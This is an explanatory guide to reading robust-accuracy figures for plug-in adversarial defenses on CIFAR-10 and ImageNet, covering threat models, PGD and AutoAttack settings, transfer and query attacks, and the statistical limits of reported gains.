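# How to read robust accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack for plug-in defenses on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

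## What a robust accuracy figure measures

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning system produce a wrong output. For an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, it is usually an ordinary photograph with small changes to its pixel values. For example, a person still sees a frog, but the classifier outputs "truck". RobustBench is a public benchmark that tests defended classifiers under one fixed procedure. On its leaderboard, an ordinary network with no defense classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and 0% of attacked ones.

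Many proposed defenses are components added to an existing classifier, such as a filter that cleans the image beforehand or a small module between two layers. Papers on these plug-in defenses mostly report their success as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the system still classifies correctly after an attack has altered each image within a fixed limit. Unlike an ordinary test score, this figure depends on the attack as well as the system, so a weak attack makes for a high score.

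### The images and the permitted change

Most of the figures come from two image datasets. CIFAR-10 contains color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, and its test set has 10,000 images. ImageNet has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Attacks on ImageNet models take far longer to compute, so researchers often attack only a sample of its 50,000 validation images.

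The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much the attacker can change an image. On CIFAR-10 the customary budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest effect on any single color value. Each pixel has three color values, for red, green and blue, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Classifiers usually work with these numbers divided by 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each stored value up or down by at most 8. That is only about 3% of the full range, but the attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once and choose the direction for each. On ImageNet the customary ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

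Some CIFAR-10 papers also report robust accuracy under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. An attacker who spreads this budget evenly over a CIFAR-10 image can move each value by only about 2.3 steps out of 255, but could instead move a single value by 127. A change that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Robust accuracies for different budgets are not comparable, so a figure is hard to interpret without its norm and ε.

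*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2021) took these budgets from earlier work, which had chosen them so that an image's true class should stay the same anywhere within the limit. A changed prediction counts as an error because of that assumption. Real attackers have no reason to respect the limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) acknowledges that this kind of threat model is "highly limited" but defends it because it is exact enough to test, and because a system that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

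### Where the component sits

Here x is the image and f is the base model, the classifier that the defense is supposed to protect. A preprocessing defense is a function g that transforms the image first, so the complete system computes f(g(x)). The function g might compress the image, blur it, or pass it through a generative model to remove the attacker's changes (purification). The budget ε limits the change δ that an attacker can add to x, the input to the complete system. The system then computes f(g(x + δ)). Preprocessing can shrink or enlarge the attacker's change, so g(x + δ) may be more than ε away from g(x).

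Other components sit inside the network. If the early layers compute h₁ and the later layers compute h₂, the system becomes h₂(m(h₁(x))), where m is the added module. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents A3, a module that rescales the activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next. In a ResNet-18, a small standard network, A3 is inserted after the fourth block and adds 0.27 million parameters to the original 11.17 million. Such modules are often trained together with the network around them, so the base model may change even when the defense is called a "plug-in".

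A component can also process the network's outputs. Some systems combine the class scores of an accurate network with those of a robust one, while others reject inputs whose scores look suspicious. For systems that can reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues ask for an additional curve showing how the rejection threshold affects accuracy on clean images, because rejecting every input would make a system hard to fool but useless.

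Some defenses run an optimization for every image at test time. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) divides these into input purification, which adjusts the image before classification, and model adaptation, which adjusts the network's parameters or activations to suit the image. The paper examines nine such defenses. Seven relied on an extra network besides the classifier, and three involved randomness, so the same image could produce different outputs. One took twice as long as its base model to classify an image, and another took 518 times as long. The added time slows evaluators as much as it slows any attacker who has to run the defense repeatedly.

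### Adversarial training and the base model

Many plug-in defenses start from a base model that is already robust. The standard way to get one is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. At each step the training program takes a batch of images, runs an attack on the current network to find changes that raise its loss (a number that measures how wrong its outputs are), and then adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower the loss on those altered images. In symbols, training looks for

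min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where y is the correct class and L the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the defender's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so a short attack stands in for it. Gonçalves and colleagues, for example, use ten steps of PGD, an attack that repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss. Two popular variants of the recipe, TRADES and MART, combine clean and attacked images in the training objective to lose less accuracy on clean ones.

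Some loss remains. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the adversarially trained models listed by RobustBench with ordinary models of the same architecture, or of a closely related one where no exact match existed. The averages look like this:

| Test | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 points |
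| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points |

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that RobustBench uses as its standard test. The best models score considerably higher than these averages. The strongest adversarially trained network on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard reaches 73.71% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images.

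When a plug-in defense has high robust accuracy, much of that accuracy may come from the base model. Gonçalves and colleagues report 47.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with their module. The same network scores 44.28% without it. The module therefore adds three percentage points, which a reader could not tell from the 47.28% alone.

### What an attack can and cannot establish

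The quantity that everyone would like to know is accuracy against the worst permitted change. Call the complete system F, with any added component included. An image counts as robust if F outputs the correct class for x + δ whatever δ the attacker picks within the budget, and the true robust accuracy is the share of test images that pass:

true robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of images i with F(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

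The attacker may leave an image unchanged, so an image that the system misclassifies without any attack counts as a failure. Robust accuracy therefore can never exceed clean accuracy.

Checking every δ by brute force is infeasible. Even if the attacker could use only whole steps, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would typically have 17 options under a budget of 8/255, and the number of combinations has more than 3,700 digits. Cleverer methods do not remove the difficulty, because the exact computation is NP-hard even for very small networks. Evaluators instead run an attack, which tries to find a δ for each image that makes the model misclassify it. An image is not robust if the attack succeeds, but if it fails, the image may be robust or the attack may have missed such a δ. The share of images that survive is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A stronger attack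 finds more errors and so gives a lower, tighter bound, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proof. A certificate proves that no change within the budget alters the prediction for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that are classified correctly and have a certificate. It is a lower bound because images without a certificate may also be robust. For one small network on the RobustBench leaderboard, certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images is 32.24% and accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.4 points. The tradeoff for this precision is a low clean accuracy of 44.73%.

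Plug-in defenses seldom have a robustness certificate. Certificates usually need a network designed for the proof, and for most large networks the provable accuracy would be far below the accuracy measured under attack. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that testing defenses that purify or modify the input against a fixed set of attacks gives a guarantee only for those attacks.

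### Why two upper bounds do not give a gain

A paper on a plug-in defense usually reports the improvement as the difference between the defended model's accuracy under attack and the base model's. Both accuracies are upper bounds on the models' true robust accuracy, so the difference between them can be larger or smaller than the true improvement.

Suppose that 45 of 100 test images are truly robust for the base model, and that the same 45 are truly robust once the component is in place. Suppose also that the component disturbs the signal that the attack follows. On the base model, the attack finds an error for 52 of the 55 vulnerable images and misses 3, so the measured robust accuracy is 48%. On the defended model, it misses 12 of the same 55, so the measured figure is 57%. A paper would report this as a gain of nine points, although the true gain is zero.

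The general relation is simple:

measured gain = true gain + (share missed on the defended model − share missed on the base model).

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) calls the missed share the model's "obscurity" to the attack. Subtracting the base model's attacked accuracy from the defended model's gives the true gain in robustness only if the component leaves obscurity unchanged. Components often change the computation that the attack has to search through, so there is no reason to expect this. A certified accuracy for the defended model that is higher than the base model's attacked accuracy would prove that the component raised robustness. Without certificates, the 57% and 48% in the example are consistent with any true gain between −48 and +57 points.

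Real cases closely resemble the invented one. Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined nine test-time defenses, one of which had a reported robust accuracy of 79.2% on CIFAR-10. When they attacked it with a method that needs only the predicted class, they measured 66.6%, the same as its base model. All nine defenses had lower robust accuracy than their original papers had reported, and four were less robust than the base model.

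The RobustBench leaderboard has further examples, because it lists both the AutoAttack result and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that any valid attack has produced so far. MeanSparse is a component that suppresses small variations in a network's activations. The neural ODE block is a layer whose output comes from solving a differential equation.

| Component on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Base model, best known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
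|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In each row, the component raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack but lowers it under an attack better suited to the component. For MeanSparse, that attack replaced the component with a smooth stand-in when computing gradients. For the neural ODE block, evaluators also tried adversarial images made for the base model. The losses are no more certain than the gains were, because the figures in the last column and those for the base models are all upper bounds, which further attacks might lower. But the gains under AutoAttack can no longer be taken as evidence that the components help.

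### Combining several attacks

Different attacks fail on different images, so evaluators often run more than one. They should combine the results image by image, counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. In the invented example below, the system classifies all five images correctly before the attacks.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
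| 1 | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | correct | correct | wrong |
| 3 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 4 | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

A paper that quoted the lowest of the three separate accuracies would report 60%. But only image 3 survives all three attacks, so the tightest upper bound they support is 20%. Attack C looks the weakest by its own score, yet it is the only one that breaks image 4. In their evaluation checklist, Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the minimum over attacks for each image before averaging over images.

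The effect is smaller with real attacks, because they tend to succeed on the same images. For the ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training, Gonçalves and colleagues measured 47.51% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, their strongest single attack apart from AutoAttack. Accuracy was 46.05% in their "ensemble" column, which counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly without an attack, under that PGD attack and under three others. Under AutoAttack, which also combines several attacks in this way, it was 44.28%. Adding attacks very similar to one already run lowers the figure little, so a table with many columns of similar attacks is weaker evidence than it looks.

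### How many images

A robust accuracy from a sample of images also carries ordinary sampling error. If the measured accuracy is p and the sample has n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). It is largest at p = 0.5, which happens to be where many robust accuracies lie:

| Images | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±1.0 points |
| 512 | 2.2 points | ±4.3 points |
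| 256 | 3.1 points | ±6.1 points |

If a defense is tested on 256 images, a reported robust accuracy of 50% is compatible with about 44% to 56% on the full test set. Slow defenses are most likely to be tested on small samples, because attacking each image takes so much computation.

Robust accuracy on a small sample can differ by several points from the figure for the full test set. In a demonstration in their software documentation, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues use 50 CIFAR-10 images and an adversarially trained model that classifies 46 of them correctly before any attack. A plain PGD attack leaves 29 correct, or 58%, and two of the four attacks in AutoAttack leave 26, or 52%. The complete AutoAttack on the full test set gives 59.53% for this model, so weaker attacks on 50 images produced lower figures than a stronger attack on 10,000. Sampling error can explain this, since the standard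 error for 50 images is about seven points.

The drop from 58% to 52% has to be judged differently, because both attacks ran on the same 50 images and the choice of images affected both figures equally. The same holds when one attack runs on two models. For example, if a defended model and its base model are attacked on the same 512 images, and only the defended model classifies 30 of them correctly while only the base model classifies another 10 correctly, the measured gain is 20 images, or 3.9 points. With separate samples of 512 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.1 points, and the gain could easily be chance. With shared images, only the 40 on which exactly one model is correct contribute to the difference, and the standard error falls to about 1.2 points. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses the same 1,000 randomly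 chosen ImageNet images to measure the clean, PGD and AutoAttack accuracies of its four main models.

Comparisons across papers rarely have this advantage. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests on a fixed quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set and reports accuracies about 0.5 points above the corresponding RobustBench scores. That shift is harmless when comparing models tested on the same quarter, but it is as large as many of the gaps between neighboring leaderboard entries. Testing on more images also doesn't correct for a weak attack. If an attack misses 12 vulnerable images in every 100, it will miss about 1,200 in 10,000, and the larger test will only narrow the interval around the inflated figure.

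## What the attacker is assumed to know: white-box, gray-box and black-box tests

The same attack can give very different robust accuracies depending on how much of the defended system it can use. A threat model is the set of assumptions about an attacker's knowledge and abilities, including the perturbation budget. An attacker may have the network's weights, know about the added component, or only be able to submit images and read the answers. Plug-in defenses complicate these assumptions because an attacker can know the base model without knowing the component.

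### What the attacker has

In a white-box test, the attacker has the complete system f(g(x)), including the weights of f and the code and parameters of g. If g makes random choices, the attacker knows their probabilities but not which choices g will make for a given image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses this definition to test nine published defenses. In a gray-box test, the attacker usually has f but doesn't know about g. In a black-box test, the attacker has neither. Some black-box attackers query the system, which returns either a score for every class or only the predicted label. Others use transfer attacks, in which they make adversarial images on different models and hope the images also work on the target.

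| The attacker has | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box, score queries | Black-box, label queries | Black-box, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the base model f | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Code and parameters of the defense g | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Random seed of g | no, only the distribution | no | no | no | no |
| Scores from the complete system | yes | no | yes | no | no |
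| Labels from the complete system | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Papers use these terms inconsistently, especially "gray-box". In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) give their gray-box attacker the base model's architecture and weights but no knowledge of the defense. In one experiment, the attacker also gets a network retrained to work with the defense, but not the defense itself, and at one point the paper calls this setting "white-box". In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) use "gray-box" for any partial knowledge of the target. Other papers call an attacker who is unaware of the defense "oblivious".

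"Black-box" is ambiguous too. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) uses the term only for query-based attacks and treats transfer attacks as a separate category. Listing what a defender might reveal or keep secret is more informative than a label, and Athalye and colleagues do this instead of redefining the terms again. Their list covers the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, the random values or their distribution, and the kind of query access.

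### One attack, three targets

PGD and AutoAttack are procedures that an evaluator can run on many different models. With a preprocessing defense, there are three common ways to set up the test:

| Procedure | How the attack chooses the change δ | Threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack f | Uses gradients to raise the loss of f(x + δ) | Gray-box |
| Attack f(g(x)) | Uses gradients to raise the loss of f(g(x + δ)) | White-box |
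| Query f(g(x)) | Tries changes and watches the outputs of f(g(x + δ)) | Black-box |

In every case the evaluator measures the accuracy of f(g(x + δ)), so the results look the same in a paper. The most common mistake is to read any column headed "AutoAttack" as a white-box result. If the evaluator ran AutoAttack on the base model alone and then passed the resulting images through the defense, the test was a gray-box transfer test. The attack never computed g, so it could not search for changes that still fool f after g is applied.

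Such a figure is still a valid upper bound on true robust accuracy, but it can be very loose. Fenaux and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and gave the resulting images to 66 defended models from RobustBench. The defended models' average accuracy fell from 87.72% to 86.13%. In Bunzel's results, average accuracy is 53.44% when AutoAttack runs directly on the adversarially trained models. Both tests use a budget of 8/255. A base model resembles its own defended version more closely than a separate network does, so the gap may be smaller for a plug-in defense, but a reader can't tell how much smaller from the reported figure alone.

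*DISCO* (2022) proposes a preprocessing defense that rebuilds the image. Under the heading "Oblivious Adversary", the paper compares the defense's accuracy under AutoAttack with figures from RobustBench and reports a lead of 17 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 19 on ImageNet. The RobustBench figures come from attacks on the complete defended models, so the paper is comparing a gray-box result with white-box ones. The lead might reflect better robustness, a less informed attacker or both.

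### Input transformations on ImageNet

The defenses of Guo and colleagues show how far accuracy can move as the attacker learns more. Their paper, which appeared at a 2018 conference, tested five ways of transforming an image before classification:

- Cropping and rescaling averages the predictions for 30 random crops of the image.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds each color value to one of a few levels.
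- JPEG compression discards fine detail, as it does in ordinary photo files.
- Total variance minimization keeps a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the simplest image consistent with them.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs, using a database of one million patches.

The researchers measured the attacker's change to an image as the Euclidean length of the change divided by that of the image. They first ran a gray-box test, in which they attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with four methods and applied the transformations only to the resulting images. The network correctly classified 40–60% of these images after random crops and 30–40% after total variance minimization or quilting, compared with 76% of clean images.

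They then retrained the network on transformed images, which made the defenses look much better. Against adversarial images made on the old ResNet-50, the retrained quilting system kept 64–66% accuracy, down from about 70% without an attack. The paper calls this a black-box test because the attacker doesn't have the retrained weights. When the attacker had those weights but still ignored the quilting step, changes of the same average size (6% of the image's length) reduced accuracy to 31–40%, roughly half the black-box figure.

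Guo and colleagues expected their two best transformations to remain hard to attack even for someone who knew them. Both involve random choices and contain steps through which an attack cannot easily compute a gradient. Athalye and colleagues got past both obstacles by replacing those steps with a smooth approximation when computing gradients (BPDA) and averaging the gradients over many random draws (EOT). On 1,000 ImageNet images and an Inception-v3 network, their attack reduced accuracy under the strongest of the defenses to 0%. The budget was the smallest in the original paper, a change of 1% of the image's length as a vector. In the original tests, the best transformations had kept more than 60% accuracy at that budget.

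The original paper criticized other defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Yet its own experiments withheld the transformation from the attacker. The paper stated this openly and noted that it gave the transformations an advantage over the adversarially trained network in its comparison. The results were accurate for a gray-box attacker, but they provided little evidence about robustness to an attacker who knew the transformation.

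### Attacks by query

A score-based attacker needs no gradient. The attacker usually tries to lower the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They submit a slightly altered image, read the scores, and keep the alteration if the margin has fallen. After many rounds the margin may drop below zero, which means the system misclassifies the image. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, works this way. An attacker who sees only labels learns much less from each query, because most small alterations don't change the label.

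Djilani and colleagues compared such attacks with AutoAttack on ImageNet models at the customary budget of 4/255. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, they measured these success rates, meaning the share of images on which the attack changed the prediction:

| Attack | What it relies on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | White-box access | 43.84% |
| Square Attack | Score queries | 16.05% |
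| SignFlip | Label queries | 4.29% |
| TREMBA | Surrogate models and queries | 3.56% |
| LGV | Transfer | 2.92% |

The figures are low because adversarial training stops these attacks. Against an undefended ResNet-50, with the same budget, LGV succeeded on about 90% of images and TREMBA on nearly as many. Black-box tests are therefore a poor way to compare strong defenses, because nearly all such defenses look safe.

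One exception is a system that combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. It ranked second of nine under AutoAttack, yet several black-box attacks did better against it than against much lower-ranked models. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network is the cause, since it resembles the models attackers use to generate adversarial images.

### Attacks by transfer

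A transfer attack starts from a surrogate, a model f′ that solves the same task and that the attacker fully controls. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, describes the procedure as finding

δ = the change with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that maximizes L(f′(x + δ), y),

and then submitting x + δ to the target. The gray-box procedure described earlier is the special case in which f′ is the base model. How well this works depends heavily on the attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made adversarial images on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on, among others, DiffPure, a defense that cleans images with a diffusion model. I-FGSM, a simple iterative attack closely related to PGD, fooled the ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images but DiffPure on only 8.7%. OPS, which computes gradients over many random transformations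 and perturbations, fooled DiffPure on 88.9%. A paper that tested only with I-FGSM would have reported excellent robustness to transfer. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025), which covers 23 attacks and 11 defenses, also concludes that DiffPure is vulnerable to them.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark used a budget of 16/255, four times the usual budget for ImageNet. At 4/255, Fenaux and colleagues found that OPS images from ordinary surrogates raised the average error of 17 defended ImageNet models by only 3.67 points. These models were not purifiers, so the two results are not directly comparable, but success rates at 16/255 should not be taken to apply at 4/255.

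The surrogate matters as much as the attack. When Fenaux and colleagues replaced the ordinary CIFAR-10 surrogates with a moderately robust, adversarially trained one, AutoAttack images raised the error of defended models by 12.77 points instead of 1.59. The best attack in their study, VNI-FGSM, raised it by 17.19 points. Djilani and colleagues saw the same pattern on ImageNet, where robust surrogates increased the success rate of the BASES attack from 1.26% to 12.55% against one of the strongest models.

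*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reports, from 36 models, that attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates transfer better than attacks built on standard ones. The larger comparisons suggest that this depends on the target. Djilani and colleagues found that standard surrogates did better against undefended networks, by 35 points on average.

More elaborate attacks combine many surrogates and use queries to adjust the weight of each. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that adjusting the weights helped little or not at all. Averaging the surrogates and checking whether each image fooled the target did better. Most of the success in earlier papers came from surrogates similar to the target, and attacking robust models remains an open problem. A defense that withstands a transfer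 attack has therefore passed a fairly easy test, unless the evaluator chose the surrogate and the attack with care.

### Defenses against queries

Some plug-in defenses target only attackers who send queries. RND adds random noise to each input so the scores fluctuate. Other systems keep a history of queries and look for sequences that an attack would produce, or limit how many queries a user can send. AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) changes the output scores but not the predicted class, so the margin the attacker sees no longer tracks the true one.

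The original version of AAA made the visible margin rise over short stretches where the true margin fell, so an attacker trying to lower the visible margin moved away from success. Once attackers noticed this, they could simply try to raise it instead. A later version mixed rising and falling stretches. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, countered it with an attack almost as simple, which alternates between lowering and raising the visible margin, switching whenever progress stalls. On one ImageNet network, RegNet-Y, this attack reduced accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% under the later version of AAA and from 79.9% to 17.5% under the original.

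Their own proposal, the Dashed Line Defense (DLD), tries to mislead the attacker in both directions. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ. If the true margin is L and its interval begins at b, the system reports one of two values:

upper value = b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)

lower value = b + hτ − h(L − b)

The parameter h lies between 0 and 1. Each interval contains many narrow strips, and the reported margin alternates from one strip to the next. With the published settings (τ = 6 and h = 0.3), a true margin of 5 is reported as 0.3 and a true margin of 4 as 0.6. An attacker who moves from 5 to 4 therefore sees the reported margin rise and discards the improvement. Every smaller margin in that interval is also reported as more than 0.3, so the attacker is stuck. An attacker who tries to raise the reported margin can get stuck in the same way on the upper values.

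Fu and colleagues tested the defense on 1,000 ImageNet images that the networks had classified correctly. They used Square Attack with 2,500 queries per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, a little over three times the customary 4/255. Besides the standard attack they ran three modified versions: the alternating tactic and two that sometimes accept a worse image in order to escape from traps. The lowest accuracy under any of the four was:

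| Network | No defense | RND (stronger noise) | AAA, original | AAA, later version | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 53.1% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 53.8% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 73.0% | 40.6% | 56.3% | 81.4% |

DLD does best on every network and, unlike RND, doesn't reduce clean accuracy. However, a better attack would probably lower its figures. The table gives the lowest of four accuracies, and counting an image as correct only if it withstands every tactic might give a lower one. More importantly, the tactic that worked best against DLD was weak even without a defense. On WideResNet-50, it left 58.1% accuracy on the undefended network and 60.9% with DLD. An attack that escaped the traps and used its queries well might lower DLD's accuracy much further.

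The paper describes how to break a randomized version of the defense. If the choice between the upper and lower value is random, an attacker can repeat the same query until both values appear, and then follow the upper one, which always falls when the true margin falls. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend the fixed version. In that version the choice follows a rule, but they did not test an attacker who knows the rule and its parameters and tries to work out the true margin.

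DLD also cannot change true robust accuracy, because it never alters the predicted class. Any image that fools the base model fools the defended system as well. For WideResNet-50, the standard attack without the defense found errors for 98.4% of the images, and the same adversarial images would be misclassified with the defense in place. The rise from 1.6% to 60.9% comes entirely from this attack failing to find errors that still exist. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the defense has no effect on attacks that use only labels, and for the same reason it has no effect on transfer attacks.

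### Whether a limited attacker is worth defending against

The main argument for white-box tests is that a defense that withstands the worst δ within the budget withstands every attacker, however poorly informed, because they all have to choose a δ within that budget. Details of a defense can also leak, and a secret component may be easier to guess than a password, particularly when researchers have published its code. Djilani and colleagues mention earlier work in which a preprocessing step unknown to attackers made attacks seven times less effective, until the attackers took account of it. Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model. They also reject artificial limits on computing power, because a defense is no more robust if an attack still succeeds but takes ten seconds instead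 of one.

Fenaux and colleagues, by contrast, call white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems, because their owners guard the weights closely. They also tried to measure how much secrecy helps the defender. Using their transfer results, they compared a game in which the attacker knows whether the target is a defended model with one in which the attacker has to guess. Knowing helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, though by at most 1.04 percentage points. The comparison tested only knowledge of whether a defense is present. Knowing the details of the component could help the attacker far more, as it did against Guo and colleagues' transformations.

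A company whose service returns only scores and limits queries may reasonably care about how hard that service is to attack. A defense that forces attackers to use ten times as many queries, or to rely on labels alone, can be useful even if it removes no adversarial examples. The result is legitimate as long as the paper states the number of queries and the outputs available to the attacker, and doesn't compare the figure with white-box results. White-box robustness is better evidence of black-box robustness than the reverse. In Djilani and colleagues' tests, models that did better against AutoAttack generally did better against black-box attacks too, though the benefit leveled off among the most robust few. DLD shows that success against query-based attacks doesn't imply robustness to a white-box attacker.

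### When a black-box attack does better

A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, including querying a private copy of the system without limit or using a surrogate instead. The best white-box attack must therefore be at least as strong as the best black-box attack. If a paper reports lower accuracy under a transfer or query attack than under its white-box attack, on the same images and with the same budget, the white-box attack has missed some errors. The cause is usually a problem with the target's gradients, which black-box attacks do not need.

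Thermometer encoding, for example, is a CIFAR-10 defense that replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000 and many small changes to the color leave the row unchanged. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack, but only 67% under their black-box attack, which used images made on an ordinary adversarially trained network. Athalye and colleagues recognized this as a warning sign. They built a better white-box attack, using a smooth approximation of the encoding, and accuracy fell to 30%, well below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone.

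The absence of this warning sign is less informative, because transfer attacks on robust models are often weak. The surrogate in the thermometer test was adversarially trained, and Fenaux and colleagues later found that such surrogates work best against defended targets. With an ordinary surrogate, the same check might well have shown no problem.

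## How PGD searches for errors and why it can miss them

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most common white-box attack in papers on plug-in defenses, and two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are versions of it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the attack its usual form. Its result depends on settings that papers often leave out, and it can find few adversarial examples even when a model has many.

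### The algorithm

For an ℓ∞ budget, the attack works as follows:

1. Add random noise within the budget to the original image x. This gives the starting point x₀.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each color value, its sign shows whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the loss.
3. Move every color value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
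4. If a value has left the budget or the valid range from 0 to 255, return it to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second point for a fixed number of steps.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and F for the complete system, each step computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(F(xₜ), y)) ].

In a simplified example, a color value starts at 100/255, the budget is 8/255 and each step is 2/255. There is no random noise at the start, and the gradient is always positive. The first four steps raise the value to 102/255, 104/255, 106/255 and 108/255. The fifth would take it to 110/255, which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to 108/255. It would then stay there unless the gradient changed sign. A value that started at 252/255 could rise only to 255/255, the maximum for a color value.

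For an ℓ2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks the whole change if its length exceeds ε. Evaluators can also run the attack from several random starting points, and an image then counts as robust only if every run fails.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images, and the final losses were nearly the same every time. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This has held up well for models trained with their method. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 45.32% robust accuracy under PGD and 44.45% under AutoAttack. But for some other defenses, the gap between the two attacks is more than 30 percentage points.

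### What "PGD-20" leaves out

The "20" in "PGD-20" is the number of steps the attack took. The label omits the step size, the number of restarts, the loss, the starting point, and whether the evaluator checked every image along the way or only the final one. Checking only the final image can miss an error, because the attack can reach an adversarial example and then move away from it in a later step.

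For a given number of steps, the step size limits how far the attack can change each color value. Ten steps of 0.5/255 change a value by at most 5/255, so an attack that starts from the original image can't use the full budget of 8/255. Twenty steps of 2/255 add up to 40/255, enough to cross the permitted interval more than twice. A table might list these attacks only as "PGD-10" and "PGD-20", without the step size.

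Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a more informative notation in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. They write PGD-10×5 for ten steps with five restarts for each step size, and give the step sizes as ε/4 and ε/10.

### Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against a seven-step attack, and it kept 50.0% accuracy under that attack. With 20 steps of the same size, accuracy fell to 45.8%. Other networks lose far more than these 4.2 percentage points.

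Huang and colleagues tested 42 pretrained image networks, each with a new output layer for 100 of the ImageNet classes. They used a small ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and counted an image as surviving if the correct class still outscored the original runner-up. For ViT-B/16, 60.1% of the initially correct images survived PGD-10×5, but only 8.4% survived PGD-200×5. The survival rate for DINO ViT-S/16 was 2.0 points lower under the longer attack. The rate fell by at least 20 points for 17 of the 42 networks.

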